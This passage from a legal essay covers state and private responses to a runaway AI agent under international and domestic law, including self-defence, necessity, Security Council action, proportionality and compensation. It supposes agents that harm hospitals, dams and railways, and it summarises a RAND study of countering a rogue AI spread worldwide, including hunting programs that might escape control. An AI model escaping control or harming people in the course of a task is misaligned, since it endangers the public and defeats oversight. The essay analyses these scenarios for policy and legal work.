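Russia used the doctrine against Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in 2014 it insisted that operations against Islamic State in Syria needed either Syria's consent or the Security Council's approval. This reversal suggests that some governments choose their position based on whose territory is at stake.

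Supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine argue that a state should not have to leave its people undefended because a neighbour has lost control of its own territory. They cite the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces entered the United States to destroy a steamboat that was helping Canadian rebels. Britain said that American officials had failed to stop the rebels' attacks. Critics object that the victim state alone decides whether the other state is unwilling or unable to stop the attacks, and nobody has to check its judgement.

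Vidmar raises a more fundamental objection in *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity*. A strike on a private group is also a strike on the country it is in, so the victim has to explain why that country has lost its protection. The doctrine in effect treats the private attack as that country's own. That may be plausible if the government sheltered the attackers, as the Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda, but it is much less plausible if the government did everything it could to stop them and failed.

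Vidmar's objection is especially strong for AI agents. Few governments could find and stop an agent within hours, so almost any of them could count as "unable". Terranova proposes dropping that word for attacks using AI, because the poorest countries would otherwise be the most exposed to foreign force. The proposal concerns armed groups that use AI as a weapon, but it makes even more sense for accidents. Under it, a victim might have to endure an attack that the territorial state was honestly trying to stop. This drawback is usually small with software, because the victim may still be able to enter the server under the plea of necessity without using force.

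### Acting before the harm

The right of self-defence is clearest while an attack is under way. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, writes that a state may generally also respond after an attack has ended if it was part of a campaign and more attacks are coming. For example, if an agent has opened the gates of one dam and is working through a list of others, the victim state may respond before the agent opens the next one.

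Whether a state may use force before an attack has begun is disputed. Terranova says that an imminent attack is widely accepted as enough. Vidmar argues that it is not, because Article 51 requires an attack to have occurred, and reads the *Caroline* incident as a case of necessity. Roscini treats the point as unsettled but says that any such right would require the attack to be unavoidable and so close that there is no time for anything except force. Nobody can lawfully use force against an attack that is merely possible. If an agent has collected a power grid's passwords but not used them, the threat would therefore rarely meet Roscini's test, just as it would seldom support a plea of necessity.

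### Can necessity ever excuse force?

Vidmar thinks the law could excuse such force after the fact in extreme cases, though the force would still be illegal. He uses the lawyer Vaughan Lowe's comparison with a driver who speeds to a hospital in an emergency. The law could permit such drivers to speed, or it could keep the limit for everyone and decline to punish a driver with a good excuse. Vidmar prefers the second approach for force, because each new permission encourages states to interpret it too broadly. A state that bombed a data centre to save thousands of lives would have acted illegally, but might escape some or all of the responsibility.

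Vidmar sees the same reasoning in reactions to NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which the Security Council had not authorised. The jurist Antonio Cassese considered the bombing morally justified but contrary to international law.

The majority view is that necessity cannot excuse force. Under Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility, no plea can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule from which states may never depart. The International Law Commission counts the ban on aggression among these norms. The UN Charter also provides for emergencies through self-defence and Security Council action, and a general plea of necessity would let states avoid the limits on both.

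The argument from the Charter still applies even if a small strike on an empty building might fall outside Article 26, as a defender of Vidmar could argue on the ground that not every use of force is aggression. The majority view is also safer, because governments would soon learn which excuses others accept and plan their strikes to fit them. A state that wants to rely on necessity against an agent should therefore keep its operation below the level of force.

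### RAND's three extreme options

Some writers worry about an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of governments. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures the United States might try quickly and alone.

| Option | Would it work? | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Highly uncertain, because buildings shield equipment; covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions | Severe damage to power grids and communications; other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate |
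| Shutting down the global internet | Probably only in part, because the network has so many routes; it could contain the AI but not remove it | Disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services |
| Releasing other AI tools, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it | Relatively more promising, but speculative | The tools might themselves escape control |

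Under the third option, the limits that keep a hunting program under human control might make it too weak to beat a rogue AI without such limits. But the hunting program could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so prevention is essential, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. The paper leaves out local measures but suggests that, if officials knew where the AI was running, cutting power to particular data centres would probably be better.

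All three options would also be hard to justify legally. Nuclear explosions that wrecked other countries' power grids would be a use of force against each of those countries, most of which would have attacked nobody. They would also breach the 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, to which the United States is a party.

A government may disconnect its own country's networks, but disabling networks abroad would breach other states' sovereignty. It could also count as a use of force if people died because emergency services failed.

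A hunting program would enter machines in many countries without their consent. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* suggests that states can design offensive systems to be lawful because they generally know the expected effects in advance. Those effects would be very difficult to predict for a program that rewrites itself as it spreads. Under Buchan's test, a government that released such a program without being reasonably confident about where it would go would be responsible for any forcible damage the program did.

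### What the Security Council could authorise

The Security Council can act without finding that anyone committed an armed attack. It only has to determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It could act even if the agent's operator were private, unknown or had no bad intent, and it would not have to decide whether the territorial state was at fault.

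Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order measures short of force, including the interruption of communications. The Council could require every UN member to make hosts on its territory cut off a particular agent, which would be more useful than bombing if the agent moved between countries. If such measures were inadequate, Article 42 would let the Council authorise force. In 2011 it authorised force to protect civilians in Libya from dangers inside their own country, so it can act on threats other than an attack by one state on another.

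In 2015, Security Council Resolution 2249 called on states to take "all necessary measures" against Islamic State, but "in compliance with international law". The second phrase left it unclear whether the resolution added anything to the rights states already had. France, Denmark and Norway still cited Council resolutions on the group to justify their operations in Syria. To avoid similar ambiguity, a resolution on an AI agent should specify which machines states may act against, what they may do to them and when the permission ends.

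The veto is the main obstacle. A resolution of this kind needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each block it. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so the two countries most likely to host a dangerous agent could veto action on their own territory. They could do so even as parties to the dispute, because the Charter requires parties to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement. The General Assembly can recommend action after a veto, but it cannot give states a new legal right to use force.

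An agent that threatened all five permanent members of the Security Council might unite them, though they could still disagree about whose officials should enter whose data centres. The Council can act quickly when its members agree, as it did in September 2001, but even a one-day response would be too slow for the hospitals.

### Could Country C bomb the data centre?

Suppose that in the hospital case some patients have died, more are in danger, and Country C's generals propose a missile strike on the data centre in Country B. Country C would have to argue that the deaths amount to an armed attack, that a private agent can commit one without anyone intending it, and that Country B is unable to stop it because its police will not arrive until morning. All three claims are disputed.

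The strike would fail the requirement of necessity anyway, because Country C has a password for the servers and its officials can pause the agent without force. A missile could also kill the data centre's staff and destroy the only key to the patient records.

The argument for force would be stronger if the agent were causing accidents across Country C's railways that had killed hundreds of people, and every attempt to block or pause it had failed. States that accept the "unwilling or unable" doctrine might then regard a strike on the servers as lawful self-defence, while those that reject it would see it as an attack on Country B. Article 51 would require Country C to report the strike to the Security Council immediately.

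## How much may be disabled, and who pays for a mistake?

A state or firm with good reason to act against an agent must still decide how much to disable. Nearly every body of law requires the response to be proportionate or reasonable, but each measures the response against something different.

### What a response is measured against

Under Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights at stake. The test compares the countermeasure with harm the injured state has already suffered. In the *Naulilaa* case (1928), the tribunal was certain only that reprisals "out of all proportion" to the original act were unlawful. The International Law Commission chose stricter wording because it feared abuse, according to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article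 51. Proportionality*.

A response can be commensurate with an injury without being equal to it. In the 1978 air routes dispute, the US order hurt French airlines more than France's restriction had hurt the American airline. The tribunal accepted the order because the dispute raised a principle that mattered to US aviation policy generally and the order was not clearly disproportionate. In a later case, Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned the dams planned there. The International Court of Justice found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource, with continuing effects on the local ecology. In both cases the judges considered the importance of the rights as well as the size of the losses.

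The scope of self-defence depends on what will end the attack and prevent more. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, adds that the response will often roughly match the attack. If a cyberattack wrecks machinery in one defence plant, Margulies would let the victim disable several of the attacker's defence plants, but not destroy its national power grid.

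Domestic law mostly applies a standard of reasonableness. A US court should make an injunction no more burdensome than necessary to protect the applicant, and Japan's police may do only what is needed to prevent the harm. A private defender has to weigh the value of what it damages against the harm it expects to avoid.

The same act can therefore pass one test and fail another. Suppose an agent has blocked a ministry's website for a day, and the only way to stop it is to shut down a foreign bank's data centre. The shutdown is necessary, but it would fail as a countermeasure because the bank's services matter far more than the website. Now suppose an agent has killed 200 people by derailing trains, and officials can end the attack by cancelling one password. Self-defence would not permit them to destroy the operator's data centre, even though that might seem to match the harm, because cancelling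 the password is enough.

### Four responses in the hospital case

The table compares four responses to the agent that is locking 12 hospitals' records. It assumes that each would stop the attack and that whoever acts has met every other legal condition, so only the scale of the response is in question. For self-defence, it also assumes that the patients' deaths amount to an armed attack.

| Response | Who is affected | Countermeasure | Self-defence | Domestic order or private defence |
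|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking one credential, such as the company's key to its hosting account | The company | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Deleting the agent from 40 servers | The company, and other customers if something goes wrong | Probably passes if officials keep a full copy | Passes if a pause would not be enough | An order passes if a pause would not be enough; private defence is doubtful |
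| Shutting the 40 servers | The company, the host, 3,000 other customers and everyone who relies on them | Might pass for an hour; probably fails if it lasts for weeks | Passes only if nothing narrower would end the attack | An order might pass as a brief last resort; private defence almost certainly fails |
| Suspending the model worldwide | The developer and all its customers, in every country | Almost certainly fails | Fails if suspending one account would work | Fails unless the model itself is dangerous to others |

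Revoking the credential passes every test because it affects only the company, which can get a new credential once the danger is over. If deletion goes well, it also affects only the company, but it is harder to reverse.

Shutting the servers is the hardest option to judge. If each of the 3,000 customers served only 100 people, the shutdown would affect 300,000, against perhaps a few hundred patients. But the severity of the harm matters as well as the number of people affected. Losing online shopping for an hour is much less serious than missing an operation needed tonight, so a brief shutdown might be commensurate with the injury. If one customer were Country B's ambulance service, the shutdown would not be commensurate, and the plea of necessity would also fail.

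Duration matters for the same reason. Margulies discusses attacks that flood a network with traffic, which destroy nothing and cause disruption that ends when the traffic stops. But an investor who cannot sell a falling share for an afternoon may lose money permanently, and a flood that continues for months is hardly temporary. Before switching the servers off, Country C should therefore decide when it will turn them back on.

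A domestic court has more freedom than a foreign government. After weighing the customers' losses against the danger to patients, a judge in Country B could order the host to shut down the servers for an hour. If Country C did the same from abroad, it would also need a legal excuse for acting on Country B's territory.

### Why a shared model is harder to stop

A machine has a limited number of users, and its host can usually list them. But a developer's online model may be handling requests from a runaway agent, a bank and a doctor at the same moment. Suspending the model could even hinder the response to the agent, since the hospitals' security staff may be using it to read their logs, much as Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack on the company.

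Whether a worldwide suspension is necessary depends on where the fault lies. If the company gave its agent reckless instructions, the developer can close the company's account without affecting other customers. If the model tends to attack hospitals when given a certain kind of task, any customer could set off the next attack, so suspending one account would not be enough. Investigators are unlikely to know which is true within six hours. A sensible order would suspend the account immediately and restrict the model only if similar behaviour appeared elsewhere, starting with the feature that lets it act on other systems.

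The disruption caused by a shutdown can vary greatly. OpenAI could deactivate its unreleased research model without interrupting any customer's work, whereas the June directive on Fable cut off every user. An order can be narrower if the developer is able to cut off some users without cutting off others, so any legal duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism should include this ability.

A worldwide suspension also affects countries that have done nothing wrong. Under the commentary in the United Nations' text, the position of those countries can count in deciding whether a countermeasure is proportionate. In practice, this makes suspending a popular model very hard to justify, because almost all of the harm would fall outside the wrongdoing state.

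### Precautions before and after

Margulies argues that every proportionality test includes a duty to take feasible precautions. On this view, if an easy technical step would halve the inconvenience an operation causes without reducing its benefit, the avoidable half is excessive. The laws of war state this duty expressly, but the rules on countermeasures and self-defence do not, and Margulies accepts that much of the proposal describes what the law should become.

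This has some existing support. The Tallinn Manual calls for "considerable care" and a full assessment, including mapping the target system, before a countermeasure. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war says cyber operations should not needlessly inconvenience civilians, although one critic regards that as American policy, not law.

Checking the target is the most important precaution when disabling an agent, because the machine sending the attack may be only a relay. Margulies would require states to gather intelligence on likely adversaries in advance, by spying if necessary. That might work against a known rival, but nobody can map every server that a small company might rent next week. It would also be odd to require an intrusion that France and the African Union consider unlawful. Calling the host and then comparing its rental records with the hospitals' logs would usually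 be a better check.

Officials choosing the least harmful means will usually revoke a credential rather than pause programs, and pause programs rather than delete them. The copy they make before changing anything may later be their best evidence that they targeted the right machine. They should also record each command they send, so that the host can distinguish their changes from the agent's.

Warning the people affected can prevent much of the loss. Ten minutes' notice would let many of the 3,000 customers save their work or move to another server. The host has their contact details, so it should send the warning, using a channel the agent cannot read.

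Precautions continue after the agent stops. Margulies wants a state to help repair collateral damage, for example by supplying a software patch, and to have independent experts review how its tools performed. Margulies concedes that the duty to repair is the hardest of these proposals to put into practice and departs furthest from existing law. That duty would be easier to meet after disabling an agent than in many conflicts, because Country C and the host both want the servers working again.

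In return for these precautions, Margulies would give states a "margin of appreciation", some leeway if the effects turn out slightly larger than strict proportionality allows. Margulies relies on the air routes tribunal's statement that proportionality "can at best be accomplished by approximation". But the tribunal also complained that neither side had given it enough evidence for a precise comparison, so it may have been describing the limits of its own knowledge instead of granting states extra room. Careful records would help a state under either reading.

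### May an automated system decide?

Margulies would let software respond to an attack without human approval when there is no time to get it. A state could test in advance whether its firewalls and milder responses would stop an all-out attack on its power grid, then let the software rely on those results in a real attack. Otherwise, Margulies argues, the victim might lose the ability to respond at all.

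Small changes in input can make such software produce arbitrary results, and a system trained on past attacks may attribute an agent to a country linked to many of them, even when the agent belongs to a company elsewhere. People also tend to trust machines too much. Margulies cites the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which software relied on a single sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down when there was no danger of a stall.

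The proposed remedy is to check the conclusions of several different methods against each other. This would catch some errors, but systems trained on similar data can make the same mistake. An attacker could also plant false evidence to provoke a response against someone else. Two automated defences might even fight each other if the host's system treated the hospitals' attempt to reach the agent as a new attack.

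Delegating the decision to software does not remove responsibility for it. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* argues that a state is always responsible for military weapons through the commander who authorises their use. The same reasoning should apply to an official who switches on an automated defence. A private firm that programs its software to enter attackers' servers could not deny intending the access, although the operator of a runaway agent might.

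As with the automated grid defences, what the software may do without approval should depend on whose system it changes. A hospital can let the software isolate the hospital's own machines, but a person should approve anything it does to someone else's server, and six hours is plenty of time to get that approval.

### Does an honest mistake excuse a state?

Suppose Country C disables a server in Country B and then discovers that the agent was never there. Under the Commission's strict rule, a state taking a countermeasure acts "at its peril" if it misjudges whether another state has broken the law. In the commentary published by the United Nations, the Commission adds that the same applies to the other legal excuses. It also rejects the idea that the United States could have won the air routes dispute merely by believing, without justification, that France had breached the agreement.

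State practice on self-defence is more forgiving of mistakes. In July 1988 the crew of a US warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree. The Tallinn Manual likewise judges a decision to act in self-defence by the information available at the time. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively concludes that an honest and reasonable mistake might excuse a state, but only when it reacts immediately to an apparent attack.

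The main argument for excusing such mistakes is that officials can act only on what they know. If the law punished every error, a careful government that was only 95% sure might hold back and let patients die. But the state that suffers the mistake is innocent even if the error was sincere, and a strict rule gives governments a strong reason to check again before acting.

Deception makes it harder to decide who should bear the loss from a mistake. *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* points out that attackers can hide their identity and direct the blame at others. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 21*, one state attacks another and plants clues that point to a third, and the victim then hits the third state in response. An agent could unintentionally create the same confusion by working through a stranger's account. If honest mistakes were a complete excuse, the framed state would have no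 claim against the victim that hit it.

The kind of mistake should matter too. A state that pleads necessity may judge the peril by the evidence it reasonably has, so a mistake about how soon surgery would stop is easier to excuse than a mistake about which government broke the law. If Country C identifies the right government but targets the wrong server, its countermeasure is not automatically unlawful, because a countermeasure may target systems unrelated to the attack. But deleting an innocent customer's files would be hard to describe as reversible or proportionate.

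Whatever rule applies, a mistake is reasonable only if the state took reasonable care. Country C could defend an error more easily if two independent sources had pointed to the server and an official had called the host. It could hardly defend one if it had let software choose the target without ever testing that software against false clues.

### Compensation between states

If no excuse applies, Country C has committed a wrongful act and owes Country B full reparation, which can include restoring the servers and paying for the losses. If an excuse applies, Article 27 leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss caused by the act". The host might therefore be better off if Country C made a mistake with no legal excuse than if it acted lawfully.

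The Commission had good reason to raise the question of compensation because without it, as the United Nations commentary explains, a state could make an innocent country pay for protecting the state's own interests. When Hungary pleaded necessity over the Danube dams, it accepted that it would still have to compensate its partner. But the legal excuses cover too wide a range of situations for one rule, so the Commission left the states involved to agree on whether compensation was due and how much. "Material loss" is narrower than damage in the ordinary law of responsibility. It would cover the cost of rebuilding a server, but probably not the affront to Country B's sovereignty.

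Tribunals have reached different conclusions about compensation when the parties cannot agree on it. Two of them considered claims by foreign investors hurt by Argentina's emergency measures during its financial crisis. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity but said that compensation would have been due even if the plea had succeeded. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), another tribunal accepted that a state of necessity had existed and made the investors bear their losses for that period. A committee that later reviewed the *CMS* award pointed out that Article 27 leaves the question of compensation open and does not require anyone to pay.

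Few governments have taken a position on whether a state that successfully pleads necessity may owe compensation. During the drafting, Germany, Russia and Britain accepted that it might, while France rejected the idea for all the excuses and Chile rejected it for necessity. That is too little agreement to establish a customary duty to compensate. The International Law Commission notes that lawful acts can require compensation, as when a government takes property for a public purpose, but that duty comes from a separate rule about property.

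It is still fairer for Country C to pay. Its patients benefit from the entry, so its taxpayers should cover the losses of a host that did nothing wrong. The court applied the same principle in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* when it made the ship's owner pay for the damaged dock. Compensation would also let courts be more lenient about honest mistakes, since excusing the state would no longer leave the victim to bear the loss.

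Companies occasionally have their own rights under a treaty. In *Corn Products v. Mexico* (2008), a tribunal held that Mexico's countermeasure against the United States could not take away rights that a trade agreement gave directly to American investors. But such agreements mostly protect investments in the country that took the measure, so they would seldom help a hosting company whose servers are somewhere else.

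### What a host or bystander could recover in court

Suppose Country C shuts the 40 servers for a day and each of the 3,000 customers loses $2,000. Their losses total $6 million. Few customers would hire a lawyer over $2,000, and those who did would struggle to find someone they could successfully sue.

If Country C's law resembled that of the United States, its own courts would probably reject the claim. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some wrongs but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to all injuries suffered abroad, even if officials made the wrongful decision in the United States.

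State immunity generally protects a government from foreign courts, so it could block a suit against Country C in Country B. US law makes an exception for some wrongs committed in the United States. But in *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an appeals court dismissed a case about spyware on a computer in Maryland because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. If Country B's courts took the same approach, the host and its customers would have to rely on their government to claim compensation from Country C for them.

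If Country B's own police shut down the agent, foreign state immunity doesn't block a claim, but compensation is still uncertain. In *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), a US appeals court refused to compensate a family after police wrecked their house to reach an armed shoplifter hiding inside. The family had no connection with him. A host whose servers are damaged when police remove a customer's agent could also go uncompensated, unless a statute provides for payment.

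Court orders offer somewhat better protection. A US applicant for an emergency order must normally deposit security, which can compensate a party if the order turns out to be wrong but may not help people outside the case. In 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order to take control of internet addresses belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals were abusing. A technical error also cut off legitimate customers, millions of them by No-IP's account. Judges who approve the shutdown of a shared server could require the security to cover other customers too.

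Private defendants have no immunity, so the customers could sue a security firm that had broken into the servers, or the company whose agent caused the emergency. But that company may be bankrupt, and many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The customers' contracts with the host may offer only a small credit for the lost day.

Country C can avoid much of this uncertainty by promising, in the notice it sends Country B, to pay for any material loss that its entry causes. It could set up a simple claims procedure for the host's customers and recover what it can from the company later. The promise would also make it easier for Country B to consent.
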